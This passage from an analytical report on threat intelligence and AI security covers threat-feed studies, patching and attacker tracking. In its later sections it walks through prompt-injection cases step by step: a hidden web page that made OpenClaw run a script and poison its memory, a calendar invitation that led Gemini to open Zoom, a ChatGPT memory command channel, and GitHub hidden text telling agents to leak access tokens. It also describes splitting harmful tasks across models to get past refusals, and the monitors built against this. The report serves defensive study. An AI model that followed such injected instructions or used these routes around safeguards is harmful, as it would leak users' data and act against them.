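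Scanners are a poor proxy for spies, though, and many of these feeds were free or cheap. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) examined expensive ones. One of the researchers interned at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors, and compared what the vendors had published about 22 attack groups that both claimed to track. On average, the vendors had only 2.8 percent of IP addresses, 4.0 percent of domain names and 2.5 percent of file hashes in common. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, the slower vendor listed it more than a month later on average, though this figure is based on only 44 indicators.

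Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. The same method gives a rough idea of how much the vendors missed. If they find n₁ and n₂ indicators independently and share m of them, the total number in existence is about

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

and the second vendor's coverage is m/n₁. In late 2018 the second vendor had 13 percent of the first vendor's indicators, and the first had 1.3 percent of the second's. By this estimate the two together saw about 14 percent of what there was to see. The vendors may have had customers in different regions, which would make the estimate too low.

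Some of the mismatch may come from names, because Bouwman and colleagues used a public list of aliases to decide which groups were the same, and Roa and colleagues have shown that such lists can be unreliable. Attackers may also use fresh servers for each victim, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did. Two vendors with different customers would then see different servers, even if both vendors were good at their work. But in either case, a customer's feed probably won't include the address used in the next attack.

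Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals who used paid intelligence and found them more concerned with saving analysts' time than with coverage. They liked small, well-chosen feeds that raised few false alarms, and many valued the vendors' written reports at least as much as the indicators. Paying for this intelligence is sensible if the reports teach analysts how a group works, but the benefit is very hard to measure.

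Free sharing has not filled the gap. Jin, Kim and colleagues collected about 6 million records in the STIX format from ten public sources, dating from 2014 to 2023, for *Sharing cyber threat intelligence*. More than 90 percent were web addresses or malware signatures. The web addresses were fairly prompt, with 72 percent appearing no later than they did on VirusTotal, a service that checks suspicious files and links submitted by users. But 19 percent of the records about attackers contained errors, and only 0.09 percent of the indicators came with a rule that a company could use to detect the attack.

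These studies suggest that buying a list is a poor way to track campaigns. They are weaker evidence about the method Hutchins and colleagues proposed, in which a company starts from the attacks attempted against it.

### What detection products cover

Bianco advises defenders to detect attackers' techniques. Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined how far commercial products let a company do this in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* They found that the October 2022 detection rules of Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic covered between 48 and 55 percent of ATT&CK's 191 techniques, counting a technique as covered if it had at least one rule.

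Many of those rules flag activity that is usually harmless, and analysts are unlikely to look at their alerts first. When Virkud and colleagues kept only the high-risk rules in the two products whose makers rated risk, coverage fell to about a quarter of the techniques.

Fifty-three of the techniques had no rule in any of the three products, usually for good reason. Known detection methods don't work well for 21 of them. Software on a company's computers can't detect others, such as an attacker reading about the company on social media. These gaps support Strom and colleagues' warning against aiming for full coverage.

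Virkud and colleagues also found 37 threats, such as particular malware or attack groups, that at least two products named in their rules. The products often assigned different techniques to the same threat, and the researchers thought both choices were usually defensible. Two analysts using different products could therefore record the same intrusion as different sets of techniques, which makes it harder to recognise a campaign across companies.

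All of this evidence is about what products can flag. A company that uses them may detect fewer techniques if it has switched off noisy rules, or more if it has written its own.

### The case for fixing flaws first

A sceptic could argue that the effort spent on tracking campaigns would be better spent on patching, and the evidence for this view has recently grown stronger. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of the breaches in the company's annual study began with an exploited vulnerability, up from 20 percent a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that stolen credentials, which had been the most common way in since the study began, now account for 13 percent.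 Mandiant's figure for exploits is almost the same as Verizon's, at 32 percent, while email phishing, the method used in the Lockheed Martin case of 2009, has fallen to 6 percent.

Companies are also leaving known flaws unpatched. The American agency CISA publishes a catalogue of flaws that attackers have already used, called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). SecurityWeek (2026) reports from Verizon's study that organisations fully patched only 26 percent of the KEV flaws they had in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024. The median time to fully patch one rose from 32 days to 43. Part of the reason is that the typical organisation had 50 percent more of them to patch. Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploitation, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* (2026), though their data stop in October 2025, before the latest AI models came out.

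Patching faster has limits, because attackers often start before a patch exists. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary of Mandiant's findings (Kutscher, 2026), gives an estimated mean time to exploit a vulnerability of −7 days, or a week before the patch.

Patching quickly is still worthwhile when the mean is negative, because a few very early exploits can pull the mean below zero even if most come after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it. The mean is (9 × 10 − 160)/10, or −7 days. A company that patched everything within a week would be safe from nine of the ten attacks, while one that took 43 days would be exposed to all of them. Mandiant's real distribution is surely messier than this example.

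Campaign tracking can't replace patching. It protected against a PowerPoint zero-day in March 2009, but that attack came by email, through a system that kept records. Many of the flaws that spies now exploit are in routers and remote-access devices, which face the internet directly and usually can't run security software. An attacker who targets such a device directly may leave nothing for analysts to compare with earlier attacks. Patching has limits too, since 69 percent of breaches start with something other than a software flaw.

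Tracking works well for deciding what to patch first. Suppose a company has 1,000 unpatched flaws, attackers are using 20 of them, and the company can fix 50 a month. If it picks at random, it will fix about one of the 20 in the first month. If it starts with the KEV catalogue and the catalogue lists them all, it will fix all 20 and have time for 30 more. The catalogue depends on people watching attackers, because CISA can list a flaw only after someone has noticed an attacker using it. But nobody has to identify the attacker or link the attack to a campaign, and any company can use the catalogue for free.

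### Who can afford it

Full campaign tracking is expensive. Adegbite called Lockheed Martin's system a multimillion-dollar investment and said it made sense only for a company likely to attract an APT. Lockheed Martin had 123,000 staff at the time and was a large enough customer to get security vendors to change their products. A bank's head of threat intelligence told Bouwman and colleagues that a team of six or seven people and their tools costs €1 million to €1.5 million a year. Leading vendors charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year for a threat intelligence subscription.

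Suppose a team costs €1.25 million a year and halves the chance of a serious breach. The team pays for itself if the company would otherwise lose at least €2.5 million a year on average, for example through a 5 percent annual chance of losing €50 million. A large bank or a missile manufacturer might well face a risk like that, but a refrigeration contractor does not. The halving is a guess, since none of these studies measured how many breaches a team prevents.

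Most organisations would do better to start with the KEV catalogue, multi-factor authentication, longer log retention and someone to read urgent alerts. Sharing information with others in the same industry may also be more useful than buying it. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company told Bouwman and colleagues that these contacts quite often supplied information before paid vendors did.

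Small suppliers matter too, though, because the intruders at both Lockheed Martin and Target got in with a supplier's credentials. Fazio, Target's supplier, relied on a free virus scanner and would not have hired analysts to study attack groups. Target could have afforded to hire them. Senate staff suggested that Target share what it knew about threats with its suppliers, which would have cost it very little.

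## Attacks on AI applications as sequences of steps

The intruders at Target and Lockheed Martin got in with a supplier's credentials, but an attacker can sometimes get into an AI application just by giving it something to read. Suppose the aerospace company's engineer has an AI assistant that reads email, searches company files and sends replies. An attacker could email the engineer instructions for the assistant to find missile designs and forward them. The engineer would not have to open an attachment, and a virus scanner would find no malware in the email.

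### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

An assistant like this relies on a large language model, software that responds to text by producing more text. For each request, the application gathers material into the model's context window, which holds everything the model can take into account at once. The material includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the engineer's question and any emails that might help answer it. The application is an agent if the model can also choose and use tools, for example to send email or run commands.

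Prompt injection means placing an attacker's instructions in text or media that a language model reads. It is direct if the attacker types the instructions into the application, and indirect if the attacker puts them in a web page, email or document that the application will fetch for somebody else. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026), the programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. He was comparing it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for data. Programmers can reliably keep database commands separate from data, but they have no reliable way to separate instructions from data in a language model, which receives both as one stream of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that indirect attacks are hard to defend against because they arrive in outside content that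 neither the user nor the developer controls.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developers trained or told it to refuse. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections. An email that asks an AI assistant to forward a document is a prompt injection, but it needs a jailbreak only if the assistant would normally refuse.

### Fooling a model and attacking a system

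Before language models became common, researchers who attacked AI mostly studied adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misclassifies them. In a typical experiment, researchers slightly alter phishing pages and report how many get past a model that recognises such pages. If they can see inside the model, they can find the most effective alteration by computing gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output.

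Real attackers seldom seem to work like this. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe Facebook's four-layer spam detector. Its top layers, which don't necessarily use machine learning, can block most attacks. The researchers also examined phishing pages that a commercial detector had trouble recognising, and found simple, decades-old tricks but no evidence that the attackers had computed gradients. They concede that some attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

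The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past detectors. The winning team needed only 320 queries, but it was the last of the top four to submit its solutions. Researchers often measure the effort behind an attack by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time.

Three years later, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade a detection system. It adds that an outsider cannot see the gradients of a company's deployed model.

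Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that real attackers attack whole systems, and the model is only one component. An input that fools the model 90 percent of the time is useless if an earlier filter always blocks it. Prompt injection resembles the simple tactics they describe, because it requires no mathematics. It also makes the steps after the model more important, because an agent that makes a mistake may send a message itself, whereas a spam filter would only let one through.

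### MITRE ATLAS and the OpenClaw case

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue covers attacks on AI systems much as ATT&CK covers attacks on company networks, and MITRE intends the two to complement each other. *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide from the security certification body EC-Council, gives totals of 16 tactics, 178 techniques, 68 case studies and 37 mitigations. The data that MITRE (2026) released in May also contain 16 tactics but only 101 techniques, so the figure of 178 probably includes sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue every month and that a project that began in 2024 has contributed to more than 20 new case studies.

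In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer built a web page with a hidden prompt injection aimed at OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people can connect to services such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The hidden text imitated the markers that OpenClaw uses to control its model (MITRE, 2026). When the agent read the page, it ran the attacker's script without asking the user. The script then added instructions to a file that feeds the agent's future system prompts. From then on, according to HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, the agent silently waited for commands from the attacker's server.

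In ATLAS, the web page is an indirect prompt injection, under the Execution tactic, and the altered file is context poisoning, under Persistence. MITRE recommends protecting the agent's memory and stopping it from using tools while it handles untrusted data. For three other techniques from its OpenClaw investigations, including escape from the agent's container to the host computer, MITRE lists the mitigations as "still under investigation". These gaps resemble the empty cells in the 2011 course-of-action matrix.

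In the same week, researchers at another company, Zenity, showed that they could also gain lasting control of OpenClaw through prompt injection. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw or Open Door?*, stresses that they exploited no software flaw. Hutchins and colleagues had warned against assuming that every compromise comes from a fixable flaw, and this attack is a clear counterexample to that assumption. OpenClaw's developers can change how the agent handles web pages, but they can't patch the model so that it always distinguishes instructions from data.

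Both OpenClaw attacks were demonstrations by researchers. MITRE says that ATLAS draws on both such demonstrations and observed attacks, but readers can easily mistake all of its cases for real attacks. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed "real-world" cases, mostly from ATLAS, and objected that academics had carried out some of them without malice and that it was unclear who would want to do the same for real. MITRE has since added a filter for each technique's maturity, which helps. The OpenClaw report labels most techniques "demonstrated" and only a few "realized", meaning that attackers have used them.

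Like ATT&CK, ATLAS lists techniques without their order. A draft taxonomy that NIST (2026) published in November also omits the order. It concentrates on attacks on agents and classifies them by features such as the attacker's goals and knowledge. MITRE partly restores the order for OpenClaw by graphing the paths that the attacks followed.

### The seven stages of promptware

Brodt and colleagues, who include Bruce Schneier, do put the steps in order. They use "promptware" to mean prompts engineered to behave like malware inside an AI application, and they divide a promptware attack into seven stages. They also reviewed 36 incidents and studies, and the last column shows how many included each stage.

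| Stage | What the attacker's prompt does | Attacks, out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Gets into the model's context | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | Gets the model to do something it would otherwise refuse | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | Finds out which files, tools and data the application can reach | 1 |
| Persistence | Stays somewhere the application will read again | 17 |
| Command and control | Fetches new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
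| Lateral movement | Spreads to other agents, applications or users | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Steals data, transfers money, runs code or operates devices | 36 |

Reconnaissance comes third here, after the prompt has reached the model, rather than first as in Lockheed Martin's kill chain, where a person chooses the target and studies it. An attacker who hides instructions on a web page may not know which assistant will read them. Once an assistant does, the instructions can get the model to list its tools and files, and then choose what to do next.

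Only one of the 36 attacks did this. In many of the others, the attackers had planned every step for a particular application, so they must have learned about it beforehand. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, found real attackers doing the same on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. One in five of the attacks they found named the target agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attackers could learn by reading the project's files. The promptware chain has no stage for this earlier research, even though a project could make the research harder by publishing less about its agents.

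Privilege escalation normally means moving from an ordinary account to one with more rights, such as an administrator's. A language model has no such accounts. Brodt and colleagues instead count a jailbreak as privilege escalation, because it gets the model to do things it is able to do but has been trained or told not to. The comparison is reasonable, but a jailbreak gives the application no new access. If the engineer's assistant has no connection to the payroll system, no prompt can make it read anyone's salary.

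An attack can persist in two ways. A malicious email can stay in the mailbox and take effect whenever the assistant happens to retrieve it. Malicious instructions in the assistant's long-term memory work more reliably, because the application adds them to every new conversation.

Command and control needs persistence because the application would otherwise lose the attacker's instructions when the session ended. An instruction to check for new commands has to remain, and the application must be able to fetch those commands from the internet. In October 2024, the researcher Johann Rehberger used a web page to plant such an instruction in ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT then checked another page for commands whenever the user started a conversation, and the attacker could change those commands at any time. In the other case that included this stage, an attack on Microsoft Copilot called Reprompt,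 persistence and remote control lasted only for the session.

An attacker who gets an agent to run code can switch from promptware to ordinary malware. Rehberger did this in two of the demonstrations, using a prompt to install malware that then contacted its own control server. From that point, Lockheed Martin's model describes the attack better.

### An attack through a calendar invitation

In August 2025, Ben Nassi, another co-author of the promptware paper, and two colleagues published a set of attacks on Google Assistant, which used the Gemini model. One attack gained initial access through a calendar invitation with instructions in its title. The instructions entered the model's context when the victim asked about upcoming events.

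The instructions escalated privileges by giving the model a new role that included opening links, which was outside its task. The attack included no reconnaissance, because the researchers had written the prompt for this assistant. The calendar provided persistence, since the assistant might read the event again each time it looked up the schedule.

The assistant did nothing suspicious at first, because the instructions were to wait for an ordinary remark, such as the victim saying thank you. It then used its permissions on the phone to open the video-calling program Zoom, a step that Brodt and colleagues count as lateral movement. As a result, the phone streamed video of the victim. The attack had no command and control, so the attacker could not change the plan after sending the invitation.

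Google could try to block this attack by filtering invitations, but an attacker could put similar instructions in an email or a document. It is harder for the attacker to avoid opening Zoom, because the attack needs some program that can send video. If the assistant had asked for permission before opening another program, the victim could have noticed that thanking it should not start a video call.

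### Thirty-six attacks, counted by stage

Brodt and colleagues argue that promptware has become more elaborate over time. Their 36 cases run from February 2023 to January 2026.

| Period | Attacks | 2 stages | 3 stages | 4 stages | 5 stages | Share with 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 58% |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 6 | 71% |

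In total, 22 attacks had four or five stages, and none had more. Counting the attacks in the paper's list one by one also gives 22. The abstract gives the number as "at least twenty-one", and the introduction gives it as at least fifteen, which is the figure for the last period alone.

Most of the increase came between 2023 and 2024, but 2023 had only three cases. The later rise from 58 to 71 percent could easily be chance. A random split of the 33 attacks from 2024 onwards into groups of 12 and 21 would put seven or fewer of the long attacks in the smaller group about 35 percent of the time.

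Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases rather than a random sample. Nearly all came from researchers, who have good reason to publish a more elaborate demonstration than the previous one. Rehberger alone produced 12 of the 36, and Nassi co-wrote three of the nine attacks with five stages. Eight of the 21 cases in the last period date from August 2025 alone. The figures are therefore better evidence of what researchers have shown to be possible than of what attackers usually do.

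The paper mentions stolen or lost money in only two of the 36 cases. In one, somebody won $47,000 in cryptocurrency in a public game that invited people to talk an AI agent called Freysa into releasing it. In the other, hidden text on web pages manipulated ChatGPT's search tool, and Brodt and colleagues' reference for the case mentions a cryptocurrency theft.

Someone else might assign the stages differently. For three attacks on Microsoft and Google assistants, the entries under privilege escalation are "auto tool invocation", "auto RAG mix" and "zero-click RAG". (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents to help the model answer.) These phrases describe the application's normal operation rather than a bypass of the model's refusals. If they don't count as privilege escalation, all three attacks drop from four stages to three, and the number of attacks with four or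 more stages falls from 22 to 19. Brodt and colleagues accept that the boundaries between stages are not always sharp and that attackers may skip or merge stages.

Having more stages also doesn't make an attack more harmful. One of Rehberger's attacks installed remote-control malware through Devin, an AI agent that writes software. It counts as three stages because the persistence and command and control happened in ordinary malware. An attack that stole email and sent phishing messages through the AI browser Comet counts as five.

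More stages can help a defender, because each one is another chance to stop the attack, but only if the attacker needs every stage. An attacker who wants only one document can skip persistence and lateral movement. The growth in stages is worrying because attackers have gained options, such as staying in an assistant's memory for months, not because each attack has become harder to stop.

Brodt and colleagues call these multistep attacks "campaigns", but each is a single intrusion as Hutchins and colleagues used the term. Lockheed Martin's analysts learned most by comparing one attempt with the next. The promptware review compares attacks by different people on different products, so it can't show whether blocked attackers come back, or what they keep the same when they do.

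### Hidden instructions on GitHub

Nakibly and Babo looked for real attempts at attacks. Both work for the security company Radware, and Babo had published one of the five-stage demonstrations. They searched about 143 million items on GitHub, mainly bug reports, proposed code changes and comments. Anyone with an account can write these, and many projects now use AI agents to read them, sort reports and review code. The agents sometimes hold access tokens, which work like passwords.

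Text on GitHub can include notes that are hidden from people reading the page but visible to an agent that receives the raw text. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, most of it harmless. Nakibly and Babo sorted this text with two language models, checked the remaining items by hand, and confirmed 2,281 items with hidden text meant for AI agents.

Only 43 of these were attacks on somebody else's agent, or about one in every 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that project maintainers use to sort reports, review code or run automated tests. In July 2026, for example, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report with Google's Gemini CLI project. The report contained hidden instructions for the project's duplicate-finding agent to copy an access token, in disguised form, to a place from which a later step might publish it.

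The hidden text included a claim that the agent was in a special maintenance mode, which fits the privilege escalation stage. It contained no instruction that would have lasted beyond that run. An attacker who gets a project's access token may not need persistence inside the agent, because the token may provide a way back in.

Even attacks this rare could be serious if one reached a project that many companies depend on. The count also leaves out attacks written in visible text. Other researchers had extracted credentials from coding agents using only comments and the titles of proposed changes. Searching for such attacks by their wording works poorly. When Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 suspicious phrases, 116 of the 123 candidates left after initial filtering were false positives, many of them from people discussing prompt injection.

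About two-thirds of the 2,281 items were hidden notes that projects used to coordinate their own agents, for instance to record that one had claimed or finished a task. Nakibly and Babo had not expected this use, which grew fivefold in four months. The notes are a risk because anyone who can comment can write a similar one. In 10 projects, 47 notes recorded that somebody had approved a change or bypassed a check. If an agent trusts such notes, an attacker might forge one and skip the review without jailbreaking anything.

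### Defences at each stage

Brodt and colleagues match defences to the stages of promptware, much as Hutchins and colleagues did for malware. These are some of their examples.

| Stage | Defence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Use separate models for the user's request and for untrusted text | Requires a redesign and limits what the application can do |
| Privilege escalation | Train the model to resist jailbreaks | Only makes success less likely; new jailbreaks need more training |
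| Reconnaissance | None listed | |
| Persistence | Ask the user before saving anything to memory | Users may approve by mistake |
| Command and control | Filter the text that the application fetches | The filter must keep up with new attacks |
| Lateral movement | Give the agent only the tools it needs for the current step | Makes the agent less flexible |
| Actions on objective | Run the agent's actions in an isolated environment | Restricts useful actions too |

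Brodt and colleagues found that researchers had paid much more attention to the first two stages than to the others. They list no defences against reconnaissance and only three each against command and control and lateral movement. Some of these gaps matter more than others. All 36 attacks had to enter the model's context and do something harmful at the end, while only two used command and control. Even in those two, blocking the attacker's later orders might not have prevented the first theft. A company with limited money would do better to start with the final actions, for which the paper lists seven kinds of defence.

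Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a simple way to choose among them. To steal data through an AI application, an attacker needs the application to read untrusted text, access sensitive data and communicate externally. This is an AND node in Schneier's sense, so removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The engineer's assistant could read outside email and search missile designs as long as it couldn't send anything out, but then it would be unable to reply to customers. Brodt and colleagues similarly conclude that every defence that prevents an attack outright, instead of making it less likely, also takes away something users want.

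Some weaker defences already have known ways around them. One design has the agent plan all its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, so that the text cannot add actions. Attackers responded with instructions that wait for a later message from the user, as in the calendar attack. Another design requires several models to agree before the agent acts. Brodt and colleagues warn that the models' failures may be correlated. Frei found the same problem in security products, and it seems likely here if the models learned from similar data.

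The GitHub study gives more encouraging results. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 attacks against five models as the targeted agents. Four of the models carried out none of the attacks, and the fifth, a small, fast model, carried out 19 percent. When the researchers removed the hidden comments before the model read the text, no attack worked on any model. Removing the comments takes little effort and doesn't affect human readers, who could not see them anyway. However, it would disrupt projects whose own agents communicate through hidden notes.

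These attackers had not had a chance to adapt to the defence. If projects start removing hidden comments, an attacker can write the instructions in visible text and hope that no person reads them first. A 19 percent success rate is also high if the attacker keeps trying. Ten different attacks, each with an independent 19 percent chance of success, would succeed at least once about 88 percent of the time. But the replay tested only whether the model would follow the attacker's instructions. A project can limit the damage when a model does follow them by not giving the project's access token to an agent that only sorts bug reports.

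No filter is likely to end this contest. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, to prove that no set of guardrails can hold against every adversarial prompt. In June, NIST (2026), where Vassilev works, presented the proof as support for monitoring AI systems continuously and updating their defences. The result resembles the Diamond Model's axiom that every system has vulnerabilities. It establishes that a successful prompt exists, but not how much work an attacker would need to find it, and a prompt that takes a year to find may be impractical for most attackers.

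Continuous updating is close to what Hutchins and colleagues recommended in 2011. To learn from each attempt, the operator of an AI application has to keep a copy of what the model read and a record of which tools it used. An attacker can edit a web page after the model has read it, and without a copy, analysts would see only that the model had sent a file to a stranger.

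## How AI companies track repeat attackers

The operator of one AI application sees only the attacks on that application, but the company that runs the underlying model receives requests from a huge number of accounts. Some belong to people who want to use the model against others or copy it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, ban such accounts when they find them. The people behind the accounts often open new ones, so both companies now track campaigns much as Lockheed Martin did.

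### Harmful tasks in harmless pieces

Most automatic checks cover one conversation at a time. An attacker can get past them by splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless and spreading the parts over several conversations, accounts or models.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested whether two models together could write working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus had the skill but refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model that anyone can download, rarely refused but usually failed. Neither succeeded more than about 3 percent of the time alone. Together they succeeded 43 percent of the time, although Claude only handled requests that an honest programmer might make. GPT-4 judged the results, but its mistakes are unlikely to explain so large a gap. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, which succeeded 24 percent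 of the time alone and 50 percent with Claude's help.

Newer models have the same problem. For *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that well-guarded models refuse. Asked directly, GPT-5 answered about 1 percent correctly. When a weaker model split the questions into parts for GPT-5 and combined the answers, it got 51 percent right. Some of those would have been lucky guesses, since the weaker model on its own scored about as well as chance.

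The same study measured how well software detects the pieces of split tasks, using AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random harmful example above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A standard detector scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the pieces. The researchers then kept each user's most suspicious requests and had a model judge them together. This raised one model's score from 0.71 to 0.86, though an attacker who adapted could still cause many false alarms. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) also gather evidence under one user ID across separate sessions.

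Neither method helps much if the attacker uses a different account for each piece of the attack. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that compares accounts. It scores how suspicious each conversation is, then groups conversations with similar content. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious conversations, a language model reads them together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

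In simulated traffic, this monitor caught split-up attacks about 30 percent earlier than a standard one, and it added almost no delay for about 99 percent of requests. Its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, which is a concern because the simulations had only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a real service probably has many more. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of them across accounts. Similar reuse by attackers had helped Lockheed Martin's analysts in March 2009.

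A company can learn only so much from the requests themselves. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker whose accounts the company cannot connect. If honest users who want the same kind of help mostly return under accounts the company recognises, it can be more suspicious of unfamiliar accounts. But if honest users also use unfamiliar accounts, or the attacker can keep retrying after a block, the company cannot stop most attacks without refusing many honest people. Sun and colleagues proved this mathematically and tested ten defences. Each defence either let the attacks through or blocked a larger share of honest requests than the test permitted. The limit was 1 percent for honest requests resembling the attacker's.

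Better software for reading requests does not remove this limit. *TwinGate* (2026), for example, links related requests without any account data, but it can't detect whether two strangers who ask related questions are sharing the answers. Sun and colleagues conclude that companies need other evidence or controls, such as reliable proof of identity or a cost for opening new accounts. As with tools and servers, an attacker has no reason to reuse an old account if a new one costs nothing.

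### The Diamond Model on an AI service

The Diamond Model's four features are easy to find in the misuse of an AI service.

| Feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adversary | The people who run the accounts, and whoever they work for |
| Capability | Prompt templates, and scripts that send them |
| Infrastructure | Accounts, payment cards, proxies, resellers and stolen access keys |
| Victim | The model's owner, its users or a third party |

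In the Diamond Model, an AI model is the victim's asset if a rival company copies it, but part of the attacker's capability if a criminal uses it to deceive people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. In two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 victims, who may never have heard of Claude. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so only someone who knew what the accounts were for could see the fraud.

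Analysts might pivot from one conversation to a group of accounts. Suppose an AI service with 10 million accounts flags a conversation in which someone is writing deceptive emails to the aerospace company's engineers. The account connected through an address that 2,000 accounts used that week, and its requests begin with an unusual template that 60 accounts have used. Forty-five accounts have used both. If the address and template were unrelated, analysts should expect only 60 × 2,000/10,000,000, or about 0.01 accounts, to share both by chance.

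The 45 accounts are therefore almost certainly connected, but they may not belong to one attacker. A reseller might route all its customers through the same address and add the same template to their requests. Even if payment records show that three cards paid for all 45 accounts, those cards could belong to an attacker or to the reseller.

The analysts have to look at how people use the accounts. If 40 of them are used to write emails to aerospace engineers, they are probably one campaign. If one is used for such emails and the others for homework and translating menus, the analysts have found a reseller with one malicious customer. The company may ban the reseller anyway, but it should not record all 45 accounts as attackers' accounts. The payment records might also reveal a dozen accounts bought with the same cards but not yet used. The company could watch or block these in advance, as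 defenders could with the unused domains in the SKHack case.

### What the threat reports say about linking accounts

Some of the best evidence in the companies' threat reports comes from outside their own services. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) links banned accounts to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for such groups. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how a lead from WhatsApp began an investigation of a Cambodian scam network.

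Google can sometimes see both the preparation and the attack. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google's analysts saw a group they call UNC6148 use the Gemini model to look for email addresses and account credentials, and later saw phishing attempts against the same accounts. This is strong evidence of a link, because the research on Gemini covered the same targets and came first. A company that couldn't see the phishing would have had only the research, which might have looked like a salesperson's work. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) also combines records from Gemini with Mandiant's investigations of break-ins.

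Reports from different companies can also describe the same activity. In its September report, Anthropic describes a group that tampered with hotel Wi-Fi to spy on guests, and notes that Microsoft had described the method in July under the name CaptiveCrunch. Anthropic considers its evidence consistent with public reports on Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) states how sure its analysts are of each link. OpenAI banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that wrote social media posts, one about data centres and electricity prices, the other about American tariffs. The tariff posts appeared on X, where another set of fake-looking accounts shared one of them and falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Accounts from both sets on X also quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours,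 and all the accounts that quoted it dated from late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI judged that the two sets were likely one network.

One of the accounts had also posted images that an earlier Chinese operation had used. OpenAI said this was not enough to connect the two operations conclusively, which seems right, since anyone can copy an image from X. Most of the posts got little or no response, so the report is more useful as an example of careful linking than as evidence of a serious threat.

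Banned operators often return. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024, when it began publishing such reports, and October 2025. One case in the report was an operation, probably from Russia, that had come back. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to its models. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions under new identities.

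### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

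MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, was responsible for less than 1 percent of the reported total.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. A typical request might ask Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which is harmless. But Anthropic noticed that variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

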